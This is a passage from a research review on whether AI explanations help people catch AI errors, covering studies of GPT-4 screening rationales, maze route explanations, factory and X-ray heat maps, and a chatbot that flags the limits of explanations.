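In another study of written explanations, by contrast, the researchers made their claims more cautious. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that Cohen, Kraus and colleagues first announced a "Persuasion Paradox". People caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes after reading a fluent explanation, and 37.5% after seeing only the AI's estimate of its chance of being right. In August 2026 the researchers posted a revision without the word "persuasion". The percentages were the same, but the differences across the four kinds of support they tested fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). This is suggestive evidence that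 written explanations make errors harder to catch, and it is consistent with the screening experiment.

### Overload, persuasion or less checking

Lane and colleagues have offered several accounts of why the rationales increased deference. In a 2025 abstract, Lane and Boussioux described the effect as occurring "under the high cognitive load of rapid innovation screening". In the conference version from the same year, the researchers put more weight on the rationales' persuasiveness and their consistency across the five criteria. Screeners may have taken a coherent story as a sign that the verdict was right. Five rationales that agree can look like five separate reasons, even though the same model wrote them all. In the 2026 version, the researchers concluded that the rationales worked by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

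The experiment cannot show that a heavy workload caused the deference, because the workload was equally heavy in every condition. Decision times can't show this either, because the timer limited them. Overload is therefore the researchers' inference from the setting.

Overload also explains the results poorly. Screeners had about as much to read whether GPT-4 objected to the missing prototype or to the quality of the idea. If the amount of text had overloaded them, the rationales should have increased deference in both cases, but they did so only for subjective criteria. Persuasion explains this more easily, because an argument has more influence when there are few facts to check it against.

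The evidence that people checked less comes partly from mouse clicks, which the researchers recorded for everyone except the 20 MIT Solve staff. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on a subjective criterion without giving reasons, screeners who clicked more were more likely to reject. Lane and colleagues suggest that these screeners searched the proposal for problems, while those given a rationale saw no need to.

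On factual criteria, however, screeners who saw rationales were more likely to overrule GPT-4 the more they clicked, with the odds rising by about a third for each 2.7-fold increase in clicks. Perhaps the rationale gave sceptical people a specific claim to look up. But people chose how much to click, so careful people may simply have clicked more and decided differently. The total number of clicks barely differed between the conditions (p = 0.09), which is weak support for the idea that rationales made people stop checking.

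A separate pre-registered experiment varied how persuasive the AI's written explanations were. According to PulseAugur's *LLM narrative explanations don't boost human decision accuracy*, a machine-written summary, the explanations made people rely more on the AI without significantly improving their accuracy. More persuasive explanations may also have made people worse at recognising when the AI was right.

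*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) identifies cognitive load as the bottleneck in screening and recommends improving the AI system, for example through its prompts or the way it organises information. That should help if screeners are overloaded, but if the AI's rationale is persuading them, a shorter one may save them time and mislead them just as often. Some MIT Solve staff suggested recording their own opinion before seeing the AI's, as people did in the apartment experiment where visible weights did no extra harm. This would take time, which screeners have little of.

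### Breast scans with increasing detail

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, came closer to testing overload, because they added detail step by step and asked people how demanding each step was. Their participants were 28 US clinicians, most of them radiologists, who diagnosed ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. Everyone went through the same five stages in the same order, with ten images in each:

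| Stage | What the clinician saw with the image |
|---|---|
| 1 | No AI |
| 2 | The AI's diagnosis |
| 3 | The diagnosis and a probability for each of the three options |
| 4 | All of that, with the suspected tumour marked |
| 5 | All of that, with areas of high and low confidence inside the marking |

After each stage, the clinicians rated mental demand and stress on five-point scales. Some of the added features increased stress. The clearest effects on diagnosis came from the AI's reported confidence rather than the amount of detail. When the AI reported high confidence, clinicians trusted it more and relied on it too much, and their accuracy fell. When it reported low confidence, they trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer.

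Those longer times are an ambiguous measure of cognitive load, because people may take longer when they are struggling with the display or when they are sensibly taking a second look. Rezaeian and colleagues interpret the longer times as caution, which a low confidence score should produce. The images on which the AI was unsure may also have been harder for people.

The fixed order is also a problem because clinicians had already judged 40 images before they reached the most detailed display. Their stress ratings could therefore reflect tiredness as well as detail, though practice could have reduced their stress. The task also changed after the first stage. Clinicians no longer began with their own diagnosis, but rated how much they agreed with the AI's and gave a different one only if their agreement was low. This format makes it easier to accept the AI's answer than to reject it, whatever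 explanation comes with it.

The clinicians also had few AI errors to catch. The AI was right 81% of the time in its own tests, so if the images in the experiment were typical, each clinician saw about two wrong diagnoses per stage. That is too few to show reliably whether people missed more errors as the explanations became more detailed. The study measured the load clinicians felt, but it does not show that this load made them miss the AI's mistakes.

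Other studies have had mixed results on whether explanations increase load. Rezaeian and colleagues cite one experiment in which people who saw explanations reported no more load than people who saw only the AI's answer, and another, with chest X-rays of Covid patients, in which load depended on the type of explanation. They also cite a study of diagnostic AI in which a combination of written, visual and example-based explanations led to more satisfaction and trust than simpler explanations did.

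Earlier research had established that complicated explanations take more work. In 2019, Lage and colleagues asked people to apply sets of logical rules of varying complexity. People slowed down as complexity grew, especially when the rules introduced new intermediate concepts, while accuracy changed less consistently. In 2020, Abdul and colleagues counted the visual "chunks" a reader must take in from a chart, checked the count against reading times, and used it to design simpler charts. They could often reduce the mental effort required without making the underlying model less accurate. Both teams measured effort more directly than Lane, Boussioux and colleagues did, but neither study shows that the extra effort makes people accept an AI's wrong advice.

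### Explanations that people do not read

People can also miss an error because they never looked at the explanation. These people are not overloaded, so giving them more time may not help.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, a 2025 online study of trust in AI advice, found that many participants spent little time on the explanations and did not always consider them in detail. The researchers then explored what made people read more carefully and whether careful readers were more willing to change their minds. This analysis cannot establish causes, but reading time helps identify people who could not have taken in the explanation. Without such a measure, when a long explanation shows no benefit, researchers cannot tell whether it was unhelpful or people did not read it.

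Skipping an explanation can be a reasonable way to save effort. Most of the screeners in the MIT Solve experiment received $15 to $20 or course credit regardless of how well they decided, so reading all five rationales would have earned them nothing extra. Experiments with mazes have directly tested whether people weigh the effort of using an explanation against its benefit.

Sometimes people have a motive to avoid an explanation even when it is easy to get. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as lenders who could see an AI's predictions of default and choose whether to see the reasons. According to Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, 2,512 people took part. They reviewed pairs of $10,000 loan requests. In each pair, the AI rated one borrower's risk of default at under 10% and the other's at over 90%.

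Participants were more likely to overrule the AI when an explanation showed that it had marked borrowers down for being female or non-White, even though its recommendation was the profitable one. But when participants' own bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, meaning that people preferred not to learn something that might make them feel obliged to give up money.

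Participants avoided the explanations less when these were described as purely financial, or when the borrowers' demographic details were hidden. If people had just been too overloaded to read, either change should have made little difference. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations that would have complemented what they already knew and improved their decisions. Chan attributes this to participants not thinking ahead about how they would use each piece of information an explanation might contain.

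## Mazes and factory inspection: explanations that are quick to check

People have little reason to study an explanation if that takes as much effort as working out the answer themselves. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggested that this is why many earlier experiments had found no benefit from explanations. They tested this in five studies with 731 people and found that a simple explanation helped people reject an AI's wrong answers on hard problems.

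### The maze task

Participants saw a maze with one starting point and four exits, and had to work out which exit they could reach. The mazes were grids of 10 × 10 squares (easy), 25 × 25 (medium) or 50 × 50 (hard). Six people tried the mazes beforehand. The researchers kept the easy mazes that all six solved, and the medium and hard ones that at least one person got wrong.

A simulated AI suggested an exit for each maze and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in a pilot study (83.5%). Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route, either as a coloured line on the maze or as written directions beside it, such as "left, up, right".

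The line and the directions contain the same information, but a line that runs through a wall is easy to spot, while people have to trace directions square by square. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so the explanation always contained proof of the error. Participants practised with feedback and then did the test mazes without it. Nobody told them how accurate the AI was.

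### Solving, checking or accepting

Vasconcelos and colleagues borrowed a cost-benefit model from behavioural economics. A person can solve the maze, check the AI's route or accept its answer, and tends to choose whichever gives the most benefit for the effort, often without consciously comparing the options. The researchers describe the model in words, and a simplified version in symbols shows its implications.

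Let B be the value of a right answer, a the chance that the AI is right, s the effort of solving the maze and c the effort of checking the route. Assume that people who solve or check make no mistakes, and that anyone who finds an error then solves the maze. Then

value of accepting = a·B

value of solving = B − s

value of checking = B − c − (1 − a)·s

In the table, a is 0.80 and B is 100, except in the last row, where B is 200. The effort figures are invented.

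| Maze and explanation | s | c | Accept | Solve | Check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, none | 5 | – | 80 | 95 | – | Solve |
| Easy, coloured line | 5 | 3 | 80 | 95 | 96 | Check |
| Hard, none | 30 | – | 80 | 70 | – | Accept |
| Hard, coloured line | 30 | 5 | 80 | 70 | 89 | Check |
| Hard, written directions | 30 | 25 | 80 | 70 | 69 | Accept |
| Hard, none, double reward | 30 | – | 160 | 170 | – | Solve |

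People overrely only when they accept an AI's answer without checking it. An explanation can therefore reduce overreliance only if people would otherwise have accepted the answer, which requires s > (1 − a)·B. Checking must also take little enough effort to be better than accepting, which requires c < (1 − a)·(B − s). For the hard maze in the table, checking is worthwhile if c is below 14.

On an easy maze, the line barely changes overreliance because people would have solved the maze anyway. Written directions don't change it on a hard maze because hardly anyone follows them. Raising the reward reduces overreliance even without an explanation. People differ in how much they mind the effort, so the model predicts changes in how often a group overrelies, not that everyone will behave the same way.

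### What the five studies found

The table gives the main estimates from the three studies that measured overreliance and had predictions registered in advance. A positive number means less overreliance. The numbers appear to be log-odds. If so, 1.74 means the odds of accepting a wrong answer were nearly six times as high without the line.

| Comparison | Mazes | Reduction in overreliance | 95% interval |
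|---|---|---|---|
| Line instead of no explanation | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Line instead of no explanation | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Line instead of no explanation | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Line instead of written directions | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Line instead of written directions | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Line instead of no explanation, with bonuses | Hard | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |
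| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

Study 1, with 340 people, compared the coloured line with no explanation. The line reduced overreliance on hard mazes, and an unplanned analysis found that it also raised accuracy there. The researchers had predicted a benefit on medium mazes too but found no clear one, perhaps because those mazes were not hard enough. As predicted, they saw no difference on easy mazes, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one on hard mazes. The study is therefore good evidence that the line helps with hard mazes, but much weaker evidence that it makes no difference with easy ones.

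For study 2, the researchers recruited 170 more people, gave them written directions and compared them with the people in study 1 who had seen the line. Overreliance was higher with the directions than with the line, and about the same as with no explanation. Unlike the rationales in the MIT Solve experiment, the directions did not make people defer more to the AI. A list of turns contains no argument that could persuade anyone. The comparison between the line and the directions is weaker because the researchers recruited the two groups at different times instead of assigning people at random.

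Study 3 was a small exploration of how low overreliance could go. For 16 new participants the line stopped where it hit a wall, and for 15 others it turned blue from that point on. Nobody in the blue-line group accepted a wrong answer, which is encouraging, but each of them saw only about three. Also, a real AI that could mark its own error would be unlikely to recommend the wrong exit.

In study 4, 114 people did half of their hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per right answer and the other half for 50 cents. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was larger. Half of the participants saw the line, and it again reduced overreliance. This is the strongest support for the main finding, because it came from new participants and the researchers had predicted it.

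Study 5 measured how much 76 people valued an explanation. They could do a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits, or also get an explanation and earn fewer credits. The offer with the explanation started at 50 credits, fell each time someone chose it, and rose each time they declined it. After five choices, the gap between this offer and 100 credits was roughly how much pay the person would give up for the explanation. People gave up about 17 credits more for the line explanation on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for the line than for written directions. These amounts are tiny, since 100 credits were worth 10 cents on medium mazes.

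The preferences fit the model, but people may have wanted the explanation to save time rather than to catch errors. They paid for the line even on medium mazes, where study 1 had found no clear reduction in overreliance.

### How far the maze results reach

Before using mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran two studies, described in an appendix, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text with the AI's answer highlighted in it. The easy version had one paragraph and the hard version had five. The effects did not look large, so the researchers stopped early and did not report the figures. They think even five paragraphs were too easy, and many participants said they had skimmed or searched the text.

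That may be right, but it also shows how easily the model can be made to fit a failure. If an explanation doesn't help, one can always say afterwards that the task was too easy or the explanation too hard. To predict a result, researchers would need to measure both kinds of effort first, for instance by timing people as they solve the task and as they check explanations. Study 5 partly does this by putting a monetary value on the effort saved.

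In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, Vasconcelos acknowledges that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take much less work to check than the task takes to do, and suggests that they may need to build new ones.

### The verifiability argument

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Many problems are slow to solve but quick to check. For example, finding a way through a maze can take a long time, but checking whether a proposed path crosses a wall takes only seconds.

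Even a poor AI is useful when people can check every answer. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies 80% of images correctly, helped by an AI that is right only 10% of the time and would be worthless if its answers couldn't be checked. The person accepts the AI's answer when it is right and otherwise works alone, which raises their accuracy to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82%.

On this view, an explanation doesn't have to be faithful to help with a single decision. If the AI had found the exit by a different process and drawn the line afterwards, the line would still show whether the exit was reachable. A faithful explanation can also be useless for checking. The apartment-price formula showed people exactly how the model worked, but not what the apartment would sell for.

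Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. They then looked at whether people with AI help outperformed both the AI alone and people alone, which researchers call complementary performance.

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Results | People with AI beat both |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3 |

In the three exceptions, people did just as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the cases themselves after the results were known. Whether an explanation allows verification is also a matter of degree, as they acknowledge, so some of these cases could have been classified either way.

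### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

Mazes have little in common with most people's jobs, but Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested explanations on two real inspection tasks in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. In 2021, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland had about ten seconds per image to look for defects in images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which were faulty. In 2024, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed at least one lesion.

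All participants saw a score from 0 to 100, and a score below 90 marked the image as possibly faulty. Half of them, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the suspicious areas. The main outcome was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty images people caught and the share of normal images they passed.

| | Workers, score alone | Workers, heat map | Radiologists, score alone | Radiologists, heat map |
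|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right AI answers accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI answers accepted | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |
| Discrimination | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

Heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points among the workers (95% interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points among the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). Neither group took longer. Nearly three-quarters of the workers with heat maps did better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

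The researchers had expected heat maps to help people follow the AI's right answers and overrule its wrong ones. In the factory, they did both. Radiologists with heat maps followed more of the right answers but also accepted more of the wrong ones. They found no more lesions than their colleagues without heat maps. They did better only because they raised fewer false alarms, on about 23% of the normal X-rays compared with about 32%.

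These experiments provide little evidence about what happens when the AI is wrong. Its accuracy figures imply that it misjudged just five images in each experiment, missing two problems and raising three false alarms. In the factory, most of the benefit of heat maps came from the 195 images the AI judged correctly. Workers with heat maps wrongly overruled it on about 3 of these on average, compared with about 13 for workers who saw only the score. On the five images the AI got wrong, workers with heat maps made only about 0.5 fewer mistakes on average.

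Heat maps probably helped the workers because they made the AI's predictions quick to check. A worker who sees only a low score has to search the whole board and may miss the fault. With a heat map, the worker can check the marked spot and see that a component is missing. Laypeople recruited online gained nearly as much on the same boards (6.3 points), so the check apparently doesn't take much expertise.

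An X-ray is harder to check in this way. The heat map shows a radiologist where to look, but a faint shadow there may or may not be a lesion. Persuasion explains the radiologists' results about as well as checking does, since they accepted more of the AI's correct and wrong answers alike and barely changed in their ability to tell them apart. Accepting more answers raised the share of correct decisions because the AI was right on 45 of the 50 images. The same changes in acceptance would have raised that share as long as the AI was right more than about 42% of the time.

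Senoner and colleagues did not track where people looked, so the difference between boards and X-rays remains a plausible interpretation. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a systematic review of 68 user studies, found that heat maps can improve performance but quite commonly have no effect or make it worse.

### Source passages and written justifications

Fok and Weld predicted that highlighted text would help when it shows whether the AI's answer is correct. For example, a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia confirms an AI's answer that Einstein was born in Ulm. But a few highlighted compliments don't confirm that a film review is positive, as an AI has labeled it, because the rest of the review may be negative.

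*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) is a close test of this idea. An AI extracted answers, such as a study's location or main finding, from three news articles about endangered animals. Participants judged whether each answer was correct, and on average 30% of the answers they saw were wrong. To check them, some participants had the full article, some had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and some had a language model's explanation.

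The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. People with the paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as people with the full article, but people with the explanations accepted more answers and caught fewer errors. There were early signs that this problem was worse for complex answers. Irons and colleagues think the full source may be safest for those.

This supports the verifiability argument, since the paragraphs were evidence and the explanations were mostly arguments for the answer. But the researchers had told the language model to justify each answer, right or wrong. It sometimes generated text disputing a wrong answer anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations. A model told to look for errors might have produced more helpful text.

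*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which reviews research on reliance, describes an experiment on language-model answers with a similar result. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people overrelied less when the answer cited sources or when a wrong explanation contained visible inconsistencies.

Students in one study were no better at judging a model's answers to maths problems when they also saw its working, although mathematical solutions should be easier to check because each step follows from the one before. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, had 19 students judge whether a model's answers to competition problems were right. The students were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the working. With about 150 judgements of each kind, a difference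 that small could easily be chance. The students had passed a placement test and could often work out the answers themselves, so the written solutions added little.

Zhu and colleagues also used AI models as judges, which let them run far more tests. The justifications of more accurate models tended to be harder to judge, especially when the answer was wrong. Training a model on people's preferences between answers could make this worse. Before this training, seeing one small model's working led the judges to reject 72% of the wrong arithmetic answers they had accepted without it. After the training, they rejected only 60% of such answers. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training made bad solutions read more smoothly. Rewriting the justifications in a different style did not help the judges, but adding outside information did, such as a fact check or a comparison with the model's other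 attempts at the same problem.

### Answers with no cheap check

Many decisions that people want AI advice on can't be checked quickly. Even in mazes, a valid line proves that an exit is reachable, but a broken line doesn't prove that the exit is unreachable, since there may be another route. Fok and Weld also suggest a small change that would make the line much less useful. If people were asked which of three exits is closest, they would need to see the shortest route to all three.

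A loan officer would need to know whether the applicant will repay, and no explanation can show that in advance. At best, a list of weighted factors might reveal an obviously bad reason, but Fok and Weld think this seldom helps. If the AI is wrong for reasons that sound sensible, the officer won't notice. Even an officer who spots a bad reason still has to assess the application from scratch, because the AI's answer may be right anyway.

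Chance also makes it harder to define overreliance in such cases. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications on which the AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, a loan officer who follows the advice both times overrelies in one case and relies appropriately in the other, even though the officer could not have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the AI could be expected to judge such cases better than the officer.

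## Signal charts: what people conclude from a highlighted explanation

A line through a maze can help people even if the AI found the exit in some other way. But when people want to understand the AI itself, the explanation has to be faithful to how the AI works. To find out how faithful, Baer and colleagues made artificial heat maps whose correctness they could control, and tested how well 200 people could predict an AI's answers from them.

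### An AI with a known rule

Participants saw line charts with unlabeled axes and guessed whether the AI would put each one in class A or class B. The researchers used a rule they wrote themselves instead of a real AI, adding a peak to every class A chart and a valley to every class B chart. Each peak or valley covered 30 of the chart's 200 time points, at a random position. The rest of the line drifted randomly and produced bumps of about the same size, so it was hard to see which bump mattered.

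The researchers used artificial charts for two reasons. With a real model, they could only have estimated which part of the line determined an answer, so they couldn't have made a heat map that was exactly 70% correct. And with familiar material, such as loan applications, people might have predicted the answers without using the map.

A fully correct heat map highlighted the added peak or valley. For the other versions, the researchers shifted the highlighting sideways until it overlapped the true region by 85%, 70% or 55%, with the rest falling on an irrelevant neighbouring stretch of line. The maps looked equally convincing at every level of overlap. Even a fully correct map showed only where to look, and participants still had to work out that peaks meant A and valleys meant B.

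Each person saw maps of only one level. They practised on 20 charts, seeing the AI's answer after each guess, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. In this forward simulation test, random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Overlap with the true region | Participants | AI's answers predicted correctly | Participants who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
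| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower at 70% overlap than with fully correct maps (95% interval 7.0 to 22.2), and 16.5 points lower at 55% (9.0 to 24.0). At 85% it was 6.6 points lower, but the interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so that comparison was inconclusive. The researchers had decided beforehand that a loss of 10 points, or two charts in 20, would matter, and they could neither confirm nor rule out a loss of that size.

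The study found no further drop in performance between 70% and 55% overlap, and could rule out a drop of 10 points. But participants were already close to guessing at 70%, so their performance had little room to fall. The result therefore doesn't mean that people cope equally well with bad and very bad maps.

A map with 70% overlap was almost useless, which is surprising because it still covered 21 of the 30 points that mattered. Someone who knew the rule could probably have recognised many of the peaks, but the practice rounds suggest that most people never learned it. The group with fully correct maps averaged clearly above chance by the seventh practice chart and stayed there, while the averages of the other three groups never clearly rose above chance. A misplaced map may have led people to study an irrelevant slope next to the peak and build a theory around it. Researchers could test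 this by letting people learn from correct maps and then switching them to displaced ones.

Everyone in the experiment had a heat map, so the results don't show whether displaced maps were worse than no map. The charts were designed to be unreadable without a map, and people with the worst maps scored about 50%, so these maps were probably useless rather than harmful. If people without a map would also score 50%, those with fully correct maps made 38% of the possible improvement. The simulated AI was never wrong, so the results also don't show whether better maps would help people catch an AI's errors.

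### Good predictions from a wrong rule

The 69% average for fully correct maps combines two very different groups. Fewer than half of the participants (23 of 51) predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers, while many of the others stayed near 50%. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. Better maps mainly increased the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants what pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 accurate predictors with fully correct maps, 12 named the peaks and valleys, 9 named something else and 2 reported no pattern. Wrong answers in the study included the overall trend of the line, how much it varied and where on the chart the highlighting appeared.

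Some of these people may have learned to recognise the right shape without being able to put it into words. Short written answers are also hard to classify, and the two researchers who classified them initially disagreed on 27 of the 200. But others may have believed in a wrong rule that happened to work on these charts. That would matter if they had to judge how the AI would treat a new kind of chart.

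Another 23 people, spread over all four groups, described only the colours, for instance by writing that the AI focused on the hot areas. They don't seem to have connected the highlighting with the line underneath it. They may have had trouble with the format of the explanation rather than its correctness.

People were also poor judges of their own understanding. With fully correct maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of people at 70% overlap and 37% at 55% overlap, although hardly anyone in those two groups could predict the AI's answers. Ratings of the explanations were related to accuracy only in the group with fully correct maps, and there mainly among the people who predicted well. A developer would have learned little by asking the other participants whether the explanation had helped.

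### What an accurate explanation leaves out

People can also misread a correct explanation by drawing conclusions about things it doesn't cover. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw a model's prediction of someone's disease risk, high or low, based on measurements such as glucose, insulin and body mass index (BMI). The researchers used models simple enough to guarantee that every explanation was faithful to the model, so any misunderstanding had to come from how people read the explanation.

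Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each. One statement was true or false according to the explanation. The other was about something the explanation left open, so the right response was "cannot infer from the explanation".

| Explanation | What it contains | What it leaves open | Correct on the true-or-false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart of two measurements | The prediction for this person at different values of the two | How important the two are | 85% |
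| Feature importance | How much the model relies on each measurement overall | Whether a higher value raises or lowers the risk | 68% |
| Counterfactual | A change in two measurements that would have led to a low-risk result | How important the two are | 53% |
| Visible model | The formula or decision tree | The combined effect of several measurements | 50% |

One of the statements about the feature importance chart was that increasing a person's BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk. It sounds like something the chart should show, but it isn't. For one of the two models, Xuan and colleagues calculated importance by taking the weight on each measurement, dropping its plus or minus sign and scaling the results to add up to 100%. Two models with opposite signs can therefore have identical charts, as in this invented example with three measurements on a common scale:

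| | Glucose | Insulin | BMI | Insulin and BMI each rise by one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in model 1 | +0.60 | +0.25 | +0.15 | Risk score rises by 0.40 |
| Weights in model 2 | +0.60 | −0.25 | +0.15 | Risk score falls by 0.10 |
| Importance chart for either model | 60% | 25% | 15% | Cannot tell |

A person who reads "insulin: 25%" as "more insulin, more risk" would be right about model 1 but wrong about model 2, and couldn't detect the mistake from the chart.

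Participants recognised such gaps most often with counterfactuals, but only 39% of the time. They did significantly worse with the other three explanations. With feature importance and the visible model, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than people who correctly said they couldn't tell.

The data from Xuan and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that easier-to-understand explanations are also more misleading. Counterfactuals fit this pattern, as they were fairly hard to understand and misled people least. But the visible model was just as hard to understand, and people were not significantly better at recognising its gaps than those of the two easy charts. Each explanation also had different statements, only one of them about a gap, so some statements may have been more tempting than others.

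There are two other reasons for caution. People may choose "cannot infer" because they don't understand an explanation, which would make a confusing explanation look less misleading. And someone may agree with the statement about BMI and insulin because they already know that a high BMI goes with diabetes, not because they misread the chart.

### Tracing the unsupported step

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, observed lay people forming beliefs about a whole model from explanations of single cases. Participants felt they understood the model, but less so once they had to demonstrate that understanding. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine lay people at length about an AI that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Applicants needed 50 points, and the example applicant, Alex, had 31.

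The nine saw three explanations of Alex's score, one at a time. The first was a feature attribution with positive and negative bars, and the second was a counterfactual. The third was a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, each showing how Alex's score would change if one factor changed and the others stayed the same. No single explanation could answer all four of the interviewers' questions: which factors had mattered most, whether a given factor had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what Alex could do to reach 50.

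Participants mostly read correctly what was on the screen. When the answer wasn't there, they rarely noticed, and filled the gap with an assumption about how the explanation worked:

- Four of the nine used the negative and positive bars to work out what would happen if a factor increased. One assumed that the factors with negative bars had low values and that Alex should raise them. But for a factor such as the share of available credit already used, a negative bar could just as well mean that the value was too high.
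- Seven thought that the factors in the counterfactual were the ones that had mattered most. But the smallest change that would be enough can leave out an important factor.
- All nine treated the steepest or most striking curve as the most important factor. A steep curve shows that changing the factor would change the score, but not how much the factor contributed to the 31 points.

These assumptions are all reasonable and may often lead to the right answer. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi call such explanations "leaky" because people need to know hidden details of how a method works to see the limits of what it can tell them.

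Providing the missing information was not enough to reliably correct people's conclusions in the interviews. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) had proposed pairing explanations so that one clears up likely misunderstandings of the other. But when participants saw all three explanations on the screen together, they often settled on the one they found most intuitive, took the others as confirmation when they seemed to agree, and ignored them when they didn't. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably help either, because it never pointed out what was wrong with the original conclusion.

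### Correcting the misreading in conversation

The researchers then built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, that tells people when the explanation on the screen can't answer their question, and why. It then shows them another explanation that does contain the answer. The chatbot uses OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to interpret the question and draft the reply, while ordinary software calculates the explanations.

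In an online experiment, 316 people saw either feature attributions or ICE curves. A third of them had only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. Another third could question a chatbot that described the explanation's limits but offered no alternative, and the rest used the full Navigator. After exploring two sample applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new ones, without the chatbot. The explanation contained the answer to four of the questions. For the other six, the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people gave it:

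| Explanation | No chatbot | Chatbot that describes limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The Navigator more than doubled the rate for feature attributions and nearly quadrupled it for ICE curves. People also did better on the questions that did have an answer, so they weren't just answering "cannot tell" to everything. For feature attributions, accuracy on these questions was 67.6% without a chatbot and 80.4% with the Navigator.

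The comparison with the group that had no chatbot overstates the effect of the conversation itself. The instructions told people with a chatbot to find out what the explanation could and could not show, and the suggested questions gave the same hint. These groups also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 minutes for the group without a chatbot. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the hint and the extra time. The comparison between the two chatbot groups is fairer because both had the same instructions and took about equally long. In that comparison, adding the alternative explanation raised recognition by 16 points for feature attributions and 26 points for ICE curves.

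Even with the Navigator, people gave wrong answers, including unsupported conclusions, to more than a third of the questions that couldn't be answered from the explanation. The test also came immediately afterwards, and it measured how well people read explanations. It remains open whether people who know an explanation's limits make better decisions with it.

### Do faithfulness scores predict human benefit?

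Developers of explanation methods seldom run such experiments. Baer and colleagues note that developers usually compare methods by calculating a score, and assume that people will understand more from higher-scoring methods. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy, describes several faithfulness measures that are not equivalent. Besides deleting the top-ranked features, researchers can keep only those features and see how far the model's output falls. They can also check whether the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its output for a reference case. Methods such as SHAP pass that last test automatically, because they are designed so that their scores add up to this difference.

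*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared such measures with people's reactions to eight versions of the Shapley values that SHAP estimates. The versions differ in how they treat a missing feature. To find out how much an applicant's bank balance matters, the method has to run the model without it, but the model needs some number in its place. That number can be zero, the average balance or another applicant's balance, and each choice can lead to different attributions.

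The 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases from lending, health, income prediction and card fraud. Across 3,735 reviews, they saw the model's risk score with or without one of the eight explanations and decided whether the case was a risk. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half.

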